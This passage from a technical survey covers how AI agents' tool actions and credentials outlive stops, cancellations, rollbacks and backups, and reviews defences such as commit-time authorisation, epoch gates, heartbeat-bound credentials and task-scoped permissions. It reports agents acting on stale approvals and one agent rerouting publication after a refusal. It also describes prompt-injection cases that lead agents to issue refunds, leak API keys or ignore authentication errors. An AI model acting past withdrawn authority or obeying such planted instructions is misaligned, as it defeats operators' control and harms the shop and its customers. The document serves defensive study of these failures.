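| OpenAI Agents SDK | Effect still happened | No late effect, and the framework refuses to put its own timeout on a tool it can't interrupt |
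| CrewAI | Effect still happened | The error arrived only after the effect had happened |

These results show that work can continue after a stop in all six frameworks, but not how often it does in practice. They also depend on how the developer wrote the tool. In the cancellation tests of the five Python frameworks, the tools ran on a separate worker thread, which the framework could not interrupt. When Khan wrote the tool as asynchronous code, which pauses at points where Python can stop it, cancellation worked in all three frameworks where he tried it. In LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even asynchronous code kept running. An operator who presses "stop" usually cannot tell how the developer wrote the tool.

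Khan found a related failure in approval steps. Five of the frameworks can pause a run until a person approves an action. If the agent requests two actions at once and only one requires approval, the other can go ahead during the pause. That is harmless if the other action is a database lookup, but not if it is a payment. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs with four language models on LangGraph. Khan chose the three tasks for these runs because they tended to trigger the problem. In customer-service tasks from an independent benchmark, models mostly made changes one at a time, though GPT-4o, an older model, requested several changes together in 9 of 52 cases.

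In one test, Khan planted an instruction in a support ticket telling the agent to issue a refund. In 121 of 400 runs, the model requested the refund together with some harmless lookups. In all 121, LangGraph issued the refund during the approval pause, so clicking "reject" at that point would have been too late.

His remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must permit each tool action before it happens. SoundGate holds an action that needs approval, blocks one that a person has rejected, releases each action only once, and blocks everything from a cancelled run. It stopped all the failures he had found in the six frameworks, and no refund went through in the 400 repeated runs. To check that it didn't obstruct legitimate work, Khan ran 20 customer-service tasks in which SoundGate approved every change immediately. All 20 changes went through, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds.

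SoundGate doesn't stop a cancelled tool from computing, and it can't recall an action that it has already released. It also protects only the actions that developers route through it, so a tool they forget can still act after a cancellation. Khan's strongest answer is to have the operating system block the agent's tools from every network address except the gate's, so that a forgotten tool fails visibly. Finding all the tools in a large system would probably take longer than installing the gate.

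### Checking authority at the commit point

An approval can become invalid without anyone cancelling the run. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes "commit-time authorisation", which means that a service must have a complete and current justification for an effect at the moment it commits the effect. He lists five parts, which the refund can illustrate:

| Part of the justification | Question for the £40 refund |
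|---|---|
| Grant | Is the approval still live, and does it cover this refund? |
| Premises | Are the facts behind it, such as the state of the order, unchanged? |
| Dependencies | Has everything that had to happen first, such as a fraud check, finished? |
| Binding | Do the amount and recipient match what was approved? |
| Eligibility | Is this job still allowed to carry out the approval? |

All five answers must come from the same justification. In logical notation, the service needs

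**∃*J* ∀*s*: part *s* is valid in *J***

or one justification *J* in which every part *s* is valid. It is not enough for each part to be valid in some justification or other (∀*s* ∃*J*).

After an order changes, a service that checks separately for a live approval and for one that matches the current order can pay a refund that no live approval covers. Suppose the agent approves a refund while the order is at version 7. The customer then returns another item, which takes the order to version 8, and a manager approves a new refund but later withdraws that approval. The agent's approval is still live, so it would pass the first check even though it applies to version 7. The manager's withdrawn approval would pass the second check because it matches version 8, and the service would pay.

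The service must also check the approval and make the payment in a single indivisible step, or the approval could become invalid between the two. This is harder if one system keeps the approvals and another makes the payments. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the approval system issue a single-use, expiring reservation for that exact payment, which the payment system uses up as it pays. Unless withdrawing the approval also cancels an unused reservation, the payment can still go through until the reservation expires, so the reservation's lifetime should be short.

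Santos-Grueiro found evidence of the problem in 17 security advisories for three agent products, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the approval did not cover what the agent did. In the other five, an approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting the approved script.

He also tested agents on OpenHands, a platform for programming agents, by revoking permission to publish finished code while leaving the code unchanged. A service that checked only whether the code had changed published it in all 12 runs, while one that checked authority at the commit point published it in none of its 12. After the refusal, the agent went on in 11 of those runs to publish to a test site for which it had separate permission.

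Warning the agent was less reliable than the commit-time check. The GPT and Claude models he tested avoided nearly all unauthorised effects when they were told in time that an approval had changed, while Qwen and Gemma models avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five models mostly went ahead, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change. In some of his tests with LangChain, another agent framework, the approval changed after the model's last turn, so a warning could not have helped. The commit-time check refused 28 writes there that LangChain would otherwise have made.

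The check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler one built directly into the service. Services that enforced the same rules themselves were equally safe, so the benefit comes from where the check happens, not from Santos-Grueiro's software. The rules must still name every fact that matters. If the shop's policy doesn't mention the state of the order, for example, the payment service won't detect a change in it.

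Approving exact effects can also make an agent less useful. In its strictest setting, Tong and colleagues' system required actions to match an approved list exactly, and the agents' success on ordinary tasks fell by 35 to 44 percentage points. A refund suits this approach better than most work because the amount and recipient are known when someone approves it.

### Fencing the nightly job

The shop can give the refund agent an epoch number and stamp it on every approval. A gate in front of the payment service compares each approval's number with the current one. Suppose the list also contains a £90 refund that the customer is not owed.

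| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:50 | The agent approves refunds of £40 and £90 under epoch 7. |
| 12:00 | The operator stops the agent. |
| 12:05 | The operator revokes the agent's credentials and raises its epoch to 8. |
| 15:00 | Staff review the list and approve the £40 refund again under epoch 8. |
| 02:00 | The job submits both refunds. The gate releases the £40 and rejects the £90. |

The stamp has to be on the approval, because the job's own credential is valid. For the same reason, a gate like Khan's would not stop these payments if it treated the nightly job as a new run. Cancelling the agent's run would not affect the payments unless each one also carried that run's identifier.

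Without a gate, the operator can pause the job in the afternoon and have staff check the list before it runs. This would work here because the shop has 14 hours. Pausing the job would also delay refunds that staff had approved themselves, unless they could separate those from the agent's.

If the shutdown happens at 02:01, while the job is running, deleting entries from the list might achieve nothing, since the job may already have read them. The operator should raise the epoch at once, which stops payments that have not reached the gate, and then wait for those that the gate has already released. The payment company may still be processing a request that timed out after 30 seconds, so the operator has to ask the company for the final status of each such request. If the job used several payment companies, the operator would need answers from all of them. Zhu and Wang propose combining these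 answers into a single certificate.

The shop must also ensure that nothing it does later returns the epoch to an earlier value. If someone restored the gate's database from a backup made at 11:55, the current epoch would be 7 again and the gate would release the £90.

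## Credentials that return after a rewind, backup restore or version rollback

Besides the gate's epoch, a restoration can return other records to an earlier state, such as a list of revoked tokens or a note that the agent has already used an approval. It can also erase the only record of a credential that still works.

| Restoration | What goes back | What stays as it is | Access that can remain |
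|---|---|---|---|
| Rewinding a session | The conversation, sometimes the files, and any approvals saved with them | Services' records, payments and credentials created since | A spent approval, if the service keeps no record of its use |
| Restoring a credential store | Its tokens, permissions and revocations | Copies that programs hold, and accounts in other systems | Tokens that someone revoked or deleted after the backup |
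| Redeploying an earlier version | Code, settings and the secrets stored with them | Issuers' records, and what the agent has already spent | An old identity that nobody disabled, or a newer version's permissions |

Researchers have studied the return of old credentials less than how agents build up memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, and counts credentials and permissions as part of that information. The works focus more on storing and retrieving it than on governing it, recovering it or giving it up.

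### A rewound session that holds a spent approval

A single-use approval is a credential that permits a specific action once, such as a manager's permission to delete one customer's data. When an agent uses the approval, its session records the use, and the service may also keep a record. Rewinding the session to a point before the use removes the agent's record. The agent then has an approval that appears unused, and only the service's record can prevent a second use.

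Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested services that do and don't record which approvals have been used. They ran Claude Code with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, restored it from its built-in checkpoints and simulated the outside services. A service that checked only an approval's cryptographic signature accepted a used approval in two out of two attempts. A service that also kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt. Two attempts are enough to show that reuse is possible, as expected, since using an approval doesn't change its signature. The test didn't measure how many real services lack a record of used approvals.

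In the researchers' scenario, a manager approves deleting one customer's data, and the approval is reused to delete another customer's data. An auditor would find a valid approval and could detect the problem only by comparing approvals with deletions. Tying the approval to a named customer would prevent this, but the service would still need to record that the approval had been used to stop the agent from repeating the approved action.

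Zheng and colleagues also found that a restored agent can pay twice even when the bank checks for duplicates. Their simulated bank recognised a repeated request by its reference number, but the restored agent generated a new number. All ten trials with a restoration produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten trials without a restoration did. An ordinary program would normally send the same request again, but a language model may not, even at its least random setting, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change its output. If the shop used the approval's identifier as the payment reference, both requests would have the same number and the bank could reject the second.

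The researchers surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found at least 45 reports of repeated tool calls and similar problems, including at least one for each framework. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool's effect would happen exactly once. Some of the reports describe duplicates unrelated to a restoration, so although the survey shows that agents often repeat actions, it doesn't show that used approvals often become valid again.

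The researchers propose a defence called ACRFence, which they have not yet built. It would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible action. After a restoration, a language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request meant the same as an earlier one, ACRFence would return the earlier result without repeating the action. If the recipient or another important detail had changed, it would block the request until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. It would also warn the agent before it reused a spent credential. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the model could misjudge a request or be misled by an attacker. For single-use approvals, a record kept at the service is simpler, and it worked in their test.

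### When several copies resume at once

A record of use can still fail to prevent reuse if two copies of an agent read it before either has marked the approval as used. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) sets out six properties that a framework should have when it saves, pauses and resumes an agent's work. One of them, "consume-once", requires that at most one resumption use a given approval and that delivering the same answer again have no further effect.

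He treats these as separate requirements because a framework can meet one without the other. For example, if the framework returns the stored result of the first delivery when the second arrives, the customer receives one payment, but the records show that the agent used the approval twice.

Khan tested five frameworks and found that consume-once held when resumptions arrived one after another but failed when several processes resumed the same paused work at the same time. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the approved action, and in the other four at least 93% did. Two processes on separate machines produced a duplicate in all ten repetitions. The longer the action took, the longer the period in which a duplicate could occur, so a slow payment is more exposed than a fast one.

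His fix requires each process to claim the approval in shared storage before it runs any step. In each set of ten repetitions, exactly one process went ahead. Without such a claim, an operator who restores the refund agent must make sure that the previous copy has stopped and that no colleague is restoring another copy.

Rewinding can also bring back a decision that someone tried to change. When a person returned to a paused step in LangGraph 1.2.9 and gave a different answer, the framework stored the new answer but never used it. If a manager went back to reject a refund, the agent could therefore continue under the earlier approval. Khan found the fault in all five LangGraph releases he tested, and it occurred in all 40 trials with each language model he used.

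An operator also cannot assume that a rule that holds in one framework holds in another. LangGraph did not repeat recorded work after a pause for approval, but it did after Khan forcibly ended the process. CrewAI repeated completed actions when it restored a run, contrary to its documentation. Khan makes no claim about how often these failures happen in practice. His code was still private when he published, so other researchers could not easily check the results.

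### Credentials missing from the restored agent's records

Rewinding an agent to a checkpoint removes its record of any credentials it created after that point. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that requests a new cloud key and plans to record its identifier before revoking the old key. The cloud provider creates the new key, but the agent fails before recording the identifier. After the rollback, the agent requests another key and manages only that one. The key from the first request still works, but the agent has no record of it.

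The reverse can happen too, when a restored agent relies on a permission or a fact that has since changed. In another of their examples, an agent restored with an old list of recipients sends confidential documents to someone who has left the company.

Products differ in what they restore. LangGraph and CrewAI save their own records, such as the conversation and task progress. The programming agent Cline and the general-purpose agent Hermes save the files they work on. Cline lets the user restore the files and the task history separately, while Hermes restores the files but rewinds only the latest turn of the conversation. In one of the researchers' demonstrations, Hermes kept the result of a passed security check after the files had returned to an infected version, and then released the infected files as verified.

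Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five frameworks, 1,735 runs in all, and restored each run from a randomly chosen checkpoint. One run could have several problems.

| Problem after the restoration | Runs affected | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint left out part of the agent's own state | 1,166 | 67.2% |
| The saved parts came from different moments | 489 | 28.2% |
| Outside facts had changed since the checkpoint | 198 | 11.4% |
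| The repeated work took a different course | 1,174 | 67.7% |
| An outside effect remained, but the agent had no record of it | 40 | 2.3% |

The last row covers lost credentials like the cloud key. Its figure is probably too low for an agent that handles payments or keys, because most of the tasks used local files, databases or simulated environments, and few could leave a lasting effect at an outside service. The larger figures may overstate the danger, because the researchers counted any mismatch that could make a task fail or change its result. They did turn 30 findings into attacks, and all succeeded, but the attacks assumed that the agent was following an attacker's instructions.

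A more complete snapshot does not solve the problem. E2B, which saves a whole virtual machine including its memory, had no missing or inconsistent internal state in these tests, but outside facts had still changed in 55 of its runs. For credentials, a complete snapshot can be worse, because restoring the refund agent's memory brings back tokens that were erased when its process ended.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether an agent could avoid the problem by changing when it saved its progress. They built 96 workflows, each with one outside action, and forced a failure between the action and the save. After recovery, 90 workflows went wrong when the agent acted before saving, and 93 went wrong when it saved before acting. These rates are high because the test made every workflow fail at the worst possible moment. The researchers conclude that the outside service has to help, for example by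 recognising a repeated request.

When an agent creates a credential, failing to record the key is worse than recording a key that was never created. The false record wastes a little time, but nobody will know to revoke an unrecorded key. The agent should therefore record that it intends to create a key before doing so, and label the key with an identifier from that record so that an operator can search for it at the issuer.

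### A credential store restored from a backup

Rewinding an agent does not undo revocations, but restoring the issuer's own database can. If *t*<sub>s</sub> is the time of the backup and *t*<sub>r</sub> the time of the restoration, a credential works again if

**it existed at *t*<sub>s</sub>, someone revoked it between *t*<sub>s</sub> and *t*<sub>r</sub>, and it expires after *t*<sub>r</sub>**

Suppose the company that runs the customer-records system restores its authorisation server at 15:00 from a backup made at 11:50. This removes the revocations that the shop's operator made at 12:05. The refund agent's access token stays unusable because it expired at 12:40, but its refresh token has no expiry date, so it works again. The shop's own records correctly show that it revoked the refresh token, so it won't know to revoke it again unless the company tells it about the restoration.

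The restored server also has no record of tokens it issued after 11:50. Services that check tokens with the server will refuse them, which interrupts legitimate programs. Services that check signatures locally will accept them until they expire, and an operator will not find them in the server's list.

Vault, a widely used HashiCorp program, stores secrets and issues credentials, and its snapshots include its own tokens. HashiCorp tells operators recovering from a serious failure to sign in to a new installation with a new root token, which gives unrestricted access. It calls this token temporary because restoring the snapshot will overwrite the installation's state. In the forum thread *Performing restore from snapshot invalidates existing auto-unseal recovery keys*, a user reports that Vault rejected such a token after a restore. This is only one user's test, but it fits HashiCorp's description.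 By the same logic, if an operator revokes a token after the snapshot is taken, restoring that snapshot should make the token work again, unless it has expired.

Vault can also create accounts in other systems, such as databases, and it deletes each account unless the program using it keeps renewing it. A copy of Vault restored from a snapshot may lack records of the latest renewals. A post in the forum thread *What is a snapshot* warns that the copy may then delete accounts that programs still need, and recommends blocking its outbound network access. The copy would also have no record of accounts Vault created after the snapshot, so it would not delete them when they expired, and they would keep working.

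### The Vault token that reappeared

In 2024, a user reported on Vault's public issue tracker (issue 28378) that a single-use token had returned after a restore. According to the issue's title, someone had used the token to create the snapshot, and it could not be revoked after it returned. The token probably still had to be valid while Vault was creating the snapshot, so the snapshot included it. Vault would then have deleted the spent token only from the live system. Zheng and colleagues cite the report as evidence that revived credentials occur outside the laboratory.

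It is unclear whether HashiCorp has fixed this. HashiCorp's *Full Vault changelog* lists no fix in versions 1.18.1 to 1.18.4, which came out between October 2024 and January 2025. A fix may have come later or under another number. An operator can check by restoring a snapshot to an isolated copy of Vault and testing whether the token used to create the snapshot works there.

An operator who needs only one lost secret may not have to restore a whole snapshot, as versions of Vault Enterprise before 1.20 required. According to HashiCorp, version 1.20 can recover chosen secrets and leave the rest of the system unchanged. Recovering secrets this way keeps later revocations in place. At launch, the feature covered only one type of secret storage. The recovered secret could still be an old one that somebody had replaced for a good reason, so the operator should check it with its issuer before giving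 it to an agent.

### An earlier version with old secrets or a newer identity

Redeploying an old release of an agent brings back the secrets stored in its code and settings. These secrets may still work if the operator kept the old identity active for a rollback, or allowed a grace period when replacing them. In either case, anyone else with a copy of an old secret has the same access it gives the redeployed agent.

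If a rollback gives an old release the identity of the version it replaces, the old release receives permissions that the operator granted to different code. Suppose a shop added a fraud check to version 5 of its refund agent and then let that version change customers' bank details. Version 4 has no fraud check, so rolling back to it under version 5's identity would let the agent change bank details without one.

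Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose rules that prevent both problems. They wrote them for agents that change their own code, but the rules also suit ordinary redeployments. Each time someone puts a version into use, it becomes a new "generation" with its own sequence number, even if the code is identical to an earlier one. The permission to act belongs to the generation, not to the code. A ledger outside the agent's control keeps track of every generation and applies these rules:

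- **Replacement:** The ledger blocks the old generation and activates the new one in a single step. With two separate steps, a crash in between could leave both active.
- **Splitting:** When several generations replace one, they divide its remaining budget and permissions. None receives a full copy.
- **Rollback:** Earlier code returns as a new generation, with a new sequence number and new authorisation. It cannot use the approvals it had before, and money already spent stays spent.
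- **Revocation:** Revoking one generation's authority also stops every generation descended from it. A descendant that was offline at the time fails at its next check.
- **A new start:** After a revocation, the code can return only with a new grant that does not derive from the revoked one.

The rule for budgets is

***c* + *b*<sub>1</sub> + … + *b*<sub>n</sub> ≤ *B***

where *B* is the original grant, *c* is what all generations have spent under it, and *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b*<sub>n</sub> are the amounts that the active generations may still spend. If the grant is £1,000 and the agent's generations have spent £600 when the shop returns to version 4, that version can spend at most £400. This applies even if version 4 had £900 left when the shop last used it.

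Zhu and Wang's prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases through each of two interfaces. It also passed all 16 tests in which they interrupted it at different points. They chose the cases themselves, so the results show that the prototype follows the rules but do not establish that it would resist a determined attacker. The prototype does not verify who sends it requests. Their proofs assume that every important action passes through the ledger's check and that the ledger never loses a record. Restoring the ledger from an old backup would break the second assumption.

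### How to restore an agent safely

The following steps combine Zhu and Wang's rules for rollbacks with the record of use that worked in Zheng and colleagues' test.

1. Choose a snapshot from before the fault began. If a malicious message misled the agent at 11:30, a snapshot from 11:50 still contains the message.
2. Stop every other copy of the agent and start the restored one without network access.
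3. Preserve the current records of use, revocation and spending. They should be in a system that the agent's snapshots never include. If the restoration would overwrite them, export them first.
4. Raise the epoch.
5. Repeat any revocations that the restoration has undone at an issuer.
6. Find the credentials, jobs and delegations that the agent created after the snapshot. Revoke them or add them to the restored agent's records.
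7. Work out which permissions the restored agent should have.
8. Delete every credential in the restored copy and issue fresh ones with those permissions.
9. Correct the restored agent's records of what it has spent and finished, then connect it to the network.

The new epoch has to be higher than any that the shop has used before:

***E*<sub>new</sub> = 1 + the larger of *E*<sub>live</sub> and *E*<sub>snapshot</sub>**

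If the operator has lost the live epoch value, the stamps on recent approvals give a minimum. It is safer to set the new epoch well above that minimum, since skipping numbers does no harm. Raising the epoch again at restoration matters even if the operator already raised it at the shutdown. For example, if a first attempt at restoration fails, the next attempt gets a higher number, and the gate rejects anything the failed copy left behind.

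For permissions, the operator takes only those that appear both in the snapshot and in the shop's current policy:

***P*<sub>restored</sub> = *P*<sub>snapshot</sub> ∩ *P*<sub>policy</sub>**

The comparison has to use the policy for this kind of agent, because the stopped agent's own permissions may all be gone. Where both sides set a limit, the lower one applies. The formula excludes permissions the shop has withdrawn since the snapshot and new ones that the older setup was never tested with.

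Fresh credentials are necessary even if some of the restored ones still work, because someone may have copied the old ones.

### The refund agent restored at 15:00

The shop's refund agent may approve refunds of up to £100 and pay up to £1,000 a day directly. In the morning, a manager gives it a single-use approval for an urgent refund of £120. At 11:50, just after the agent approves the £40 and £90 refunds, a snapshot is made of its whole machine. The agent uses the single-use approval at 11:52. At 15:00, the shop decides to restore the agent from the snapshot.

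| Item | In the 11:50 snapshot | Actual position at 15:00 | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google API key | Working | Deleted at 12:05 | Issues a new key |
| Access token for customer records | Valid until 12:40 | Expired | Obtains a new one |
| Refresh token for customer records | Working | Revoked at 12:05 | Obtains a new one under a new grant |
| Cloud role session | Valid until 21:00 | Blocked by AWS's rule | Leaves the rule in place and opens a new session |
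| Manager's approval for £120 | Unspent | Spent at 11:52 | Marks it as spent |
| Money paid today | £600 | £720 | Lets the agent pay £280 more |
| Sub-agent's token from the courier | Absent | Valid until 19:55 | Asks the courier to cancel it |
| Epoch | 7 | 8 | Raises it to 9 |

The snapshot contains four credentials that appear to work, but their issuers or AWS's rule would block them all. The cloud session needs the most care because its credentials have not expired and only the rule blocks them. If someone removed the rule to tidy up, or restored the role's settings from a morning backup, the old session would work again until 21:00.

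Marking the manager's approval as spent corrects the agent's records but does not protect the shop if another copy of the approval is used. The payment service needs its own record of which approvals have been spent. If it checked only the signature, it could accept the copy and pay another £120.

The courier's token would be easy to miss because the sub-agent obtained it at 11:55 and the snapshot has no record of it. The operator has to find it in the list of credentials made during the shutdown or in the logs from 11:50 to 12:00.

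Suppose the shop changed its policy after the incident. Refund agents can now approve at most £50, can no longer see payment details and may now issue vouchers. The restored agent can approve refunds of up to £50 and look up addresses, because both the snapshot and the new policy allow this. It cannot see payment details, and it cannot issue vouchers until staff have tested it with that permission.

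Raising the epoch to 9 would make the gate reject the £40 refund at 02:00 along with the £90, because staff had approved the £40 again under epoch 8. They have to approve it once more under epoch 9. The shop could avoid this in future by giving staff approvals a separate epoch that does not change when the agent is restored.

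## Designs that limit how long an agent's access can last

Most of the refund agent's access continued until an operator found and ended it. A shop can instead set up access that expires unless it is renewed, or credentials that are useless to anyone who copies them. None of the designs below does everything, so operators usually need to combine several.

### Short-lived tokens for a verified program

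An agent with a static key has to store it somewhere. Workload identity avoids this because the platform running the program vouches for it. SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it:

1. An administrator registers which program should receive which identity.
2. The agent starts and asks a SPIRE component on the same machine for its identity. It presents no secret.
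3. The component asks the operating system or Kubernetes which program is calling, and compares the answer with the registration. This check is known as attestation.
4. If they match, the agent receives a short-lived certificate or token, which SPIRE renews while the program runs.

Cloud platforms accept similar evidence through OpenID Connect, a standard for signed statements of identity. The agent sends the cloud's token service an identity token signed by its own platform. The service checks the signature and the program's name, then returns temporary credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposed login system for agents, uses this method for cloud access so that there are no static keys to protect.

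Ending the process also ends the renewals. If the refund agent had used five-minute tokens for customer records, even one issued just before 12:00 would have stopped working by 12:06, including the minute of clock tolerance. This helps only if the lifetime is short. SPIFFE certificates typically last an hour, as Deochake (2026) notes in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, so a stopped agent's certificate could keep working for up to an hour.

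Attestation identifies a program but does not establish that it should still be running. A leftover worker or a restored copy under the same account would pass the check and receive new tokens until an administrator deleted the registration. The nightly job would still receive a token at 02:00. An agent can also exchange a short-lived identity token for a cloud session that lasts much longer. If it did so at 11:59 and the role allowed 12-hour sessions, the session would last until 23:59.

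### Credentials that lapse without a heartbeat

In Deochake's design, HBHC, an agent's access depends on a parent, which can be another agent or a controller run by the operator. The parent regularly signs a short message called a heartbeat.

1. The parent creates a key for each agent below it and issues a credential that is tied to the parent's own public key.
2. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a heartbeat containing the current time period and sends it to the agents.
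3. To call a service, an agent signs a random challenge from the service together with the latest heartbeat.
4. The service checks both signatures and rejects a heartbeat that is more than 30 seconds old. It needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key.

If *a* is the maximum age of a heartbeat, *h* the interval between heartbeats and *d* the largest clock error, agents lose access after the parent stops within

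***a* + *h* + *d***

With accurate clocks, the limit is 40 seconds. Deochake calls this a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, based on a one-hour token. The improvement over a five-minute token is 7.5-fold.

In one test, Deochake killed the parent of five workers that used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. With ordinary OAuth tokens, the workers made 175 more tool calls in about 45 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that. In another test, a worker received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors. It kept trying, but all ten of its calls failed, so the limit did not depend on the model's cooperation.

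The main drawback is that lost heartbeats also stop legitimate agents. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats went missing, services refused 0.15% of legitimate requests. Reducing the maximum age from 30 seconds to 10 raised this to 1.11%. The simulation treated each loss as independent, but a real network failure could block every heartbeat for a minute and stop all the agents together. Clock errors can also prolong access; a service whose clock was 30 seconds slow accepted credentials for 70 seconds.

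HBHC can also cut off one agent by no longer sending it heartbeats. This is weaker than stopping the parent, because all the parent's agents use the same heartbeat and a sibling could pass it to the agent that was cut off. Anyone who steals the parent's signing key can produce heartbeats until every service stops trusting that key. The key should also be kept out of the agent's snapshots, because a restored parent with its key could start sending new heartbeats, even though a restored agent cannot use its old ones.

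*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes a version in which a hardware device signs the heartbeats. When the researchers detached the device from a machine running 16 processes, the software killed all 16, the first after 293 milliseconds. Relying on one device also caused a failure when 16 agents started at once. Their requests to the device collided, and all 16 halted even though the device was genuine.

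### A gateway that keeps the secret

A gateway lets an agent use an API key without holding it:

1. The agent sends a request to the gateway without the key, and proves its own identity, for example with a SPIFFE certificate.
2. The gateway checks whether this agent may make this request.
3. The gateway adds the key and forwards the request to the service.
4. The gateway returns the service's reply without the key.

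@IT, a Japanese technology site, gives the example of an attack in which a customer's enquiry leads an agent to data containing a hidden instruction to send its credentials to an outside address. The agent obeys and leaks three API keys from its settings file. An agent behind a gateway would have no keys to leak, and its logs and snapshots wouldn't contain any either.

A gateway also makes shared keys easier to manage. If the refund agent and the product-description program both reached Google through a gateway, the operator could block the refund agent there without deleting the key they share. The block would apply to the agent's next request, without waiting for a deletion to spread through Google's systems.

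Subramanian and Sengupta propose a similar design, a "credential wallet" that runs as a separate process and produces the proofs an agent needs without revealing the underlying credential. They recommend that every refusal use the same message, because different messages could help an attacker work out the wallet's rules.

Some brokers give the agent a temporary token instead. A post from the Cloud Security Alliance describes a broker that checks each request against the maximum permissions the application may grant, then issues a token for one task. Because the agent holds this token, the token has a revocation window like any other.

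While the gateway accepts an agent, a malicious instruction can still make the agent send harmful requests, and the gateway will add a valid key to them. An intruder who takes over the gateway can use every key in it, and a gateway failure stops all the agents behind it. The operator also has to block direct connections to outside services, or an agent that finds another key can bypass the gateway.

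### Tokens tied to a key

A thief can use an ordinary bearer token from anywhere. DPoP, an OAuth extension whose name stands for "demonstrating proof of possession", ties the token to a private key:

1. The agent creates a pair of keys and signs its token request with the private one.
2. The authorisation server records a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
3. For each call, the agent signs a short proof that names the web address, the type of request and the time.
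4. The service checks that the proof is recent and that its key matches the fingerprint.

Mutual TLS achieves the same result inside the encrypted connection. The agent presents a certificate when it connects, and the service checks that the certificate matches a fingerprint in the token.

The protection depends on the private key being harder to copy than the token. *Agent Authenticator* proposes creating a separate key for each service in secure hardware, which signs messages but does not release the key. A snapshot of the refund agent's machine would then contain its tokens but not its keys. A copy restored from that snapshot could use the tokens on the same machine until they expired, but could not use them on another machine.

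Key binding doesn't shorten a token's life. If a leftover process could still use the hardware to sign, the customer-records service would accept its requests until 12:41. But the operator could delete the private key at 12:00, which would make every token tied to it useless, even at services that check tokens locally. An intruder might have collected signed proofs before then, so services should accept only recent proofs or require each one to include a random value that the service has just issued.

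Microsoft offers a related control called token protection. It requires device-bound tokens, so a thief cannot use a stolen refresh token to request access tokens, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026).

### Permissions that end with the task

A token's expiry time is a guess at how long the agent will need it. A system can instead end a permission when the work that required it ends. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) calls this task scoping when the permission describes an action or workflow, and distinguishes it from resource scoping. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that such a permission name the resource, the operation, any limits on values, the expiry time, whether the agent may delegate it and what approval it needs. For the urgent refund in the last section, the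 permission might allow one payment of £120 to one customer before 12:30, with the manager's approval and no delegation.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, tested this approach on programming agents. His program, Portico, controls which tools and files an agent can use:

1. A developer writes a contract. It lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, which events end each temporary permission and what is always forbidden.
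2. When the agent needs another file, it asks Portico, which decides from the contract. The model's explanation of why it needs the file carries no weight.
3. If the contract allows the request, Portico issues a handle, a reference that works only for the named file and type of action.
4. When a trusted event ends the subtask, Portico removes the handle and rejects any later use. Passing a test that Portico itself started counts as a trusted event, but a statement from the model that it has finished does not.

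In one example, an agent adding a timeout option needs to edit a second file. It gets access to that file until the tests pass.

Most of the experiments used Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open-weight programming model. Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both succeeded in all ten runs of one test. When the agent later tried to reread the temporary file, Portico blocked it every time and the other version always allowed it. In six further cases where the agent tried to write with an old handle, Portico blocked every attempt and the other version blocked none.

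These results follow almost directly from the design, since one version withdraws permissions and the other doesn't. They show that Portico works as intended, but not how often agents misuse old permissions. The drop in task completion is more informative. On a broader set of programming tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with Portico, compared with 180 with a fixed list of permitted tools. Agents stayed within the contract in every run with Portico and in 92% of runs with the fixed list. With a version of Portico that granted nothing beyond the initial permissions, agents succeeded in only 21% of runs.

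A supplementary test on real software projects showed a larger drop in task completion. Agents completed 31 of 42 tasks with Portico and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended a permission too early and provided no way to restore it, and some models did not request permission again.

Portico depends on well-written contracts, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long they take to write. He used the same contracts to set the rules and to score most runs, so a mistaken contract could produce a perfect score. Portico covers only tools that developers route through it. If a permission ends while a call is in progress, the call needs another check just before it takes effect.

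Software can also derive permissions from the user's request. Under PAuth, the method described in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a request to transfer $100 to Bob authorises that transfer and leaves no permission behind. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) tested PAuth against attacks in which a later task reuses an old approval, and none succeeded. Progent, a system that writes a new policy for each task, reduced the attacks' success rate to at most 0.9%. However, users must approve legitimate actions again in every new task. Frequent requests can lead people to approve without reading, a risk that South also raises.

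*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that separate permissions for every task were never practical for employees but are practical for agents. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out which permissions the task requires when it assigns the work.

### Revocation messages between services

Issuers can tell services about a revocation through the OpenID Shared Signals Framework. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events, such as "session revoked".

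1. A service arranges to receive events from an identity provider.
2. When someone revokes a session, the provider signs an event that identifies it.
3. The provider sends the event, or the service collects it.
4. The service acknowledges the event and stops accepting the session.

Microsoft's version, continuous access evaluation, is based on CAEP. Because a service can reject a token before it expires, Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes. Microsoft argues that fewer renewals make services more resilient. Graslie explains in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* that only programs that can respond when a service rejects a token mid-session receive the longer-lived tokens.

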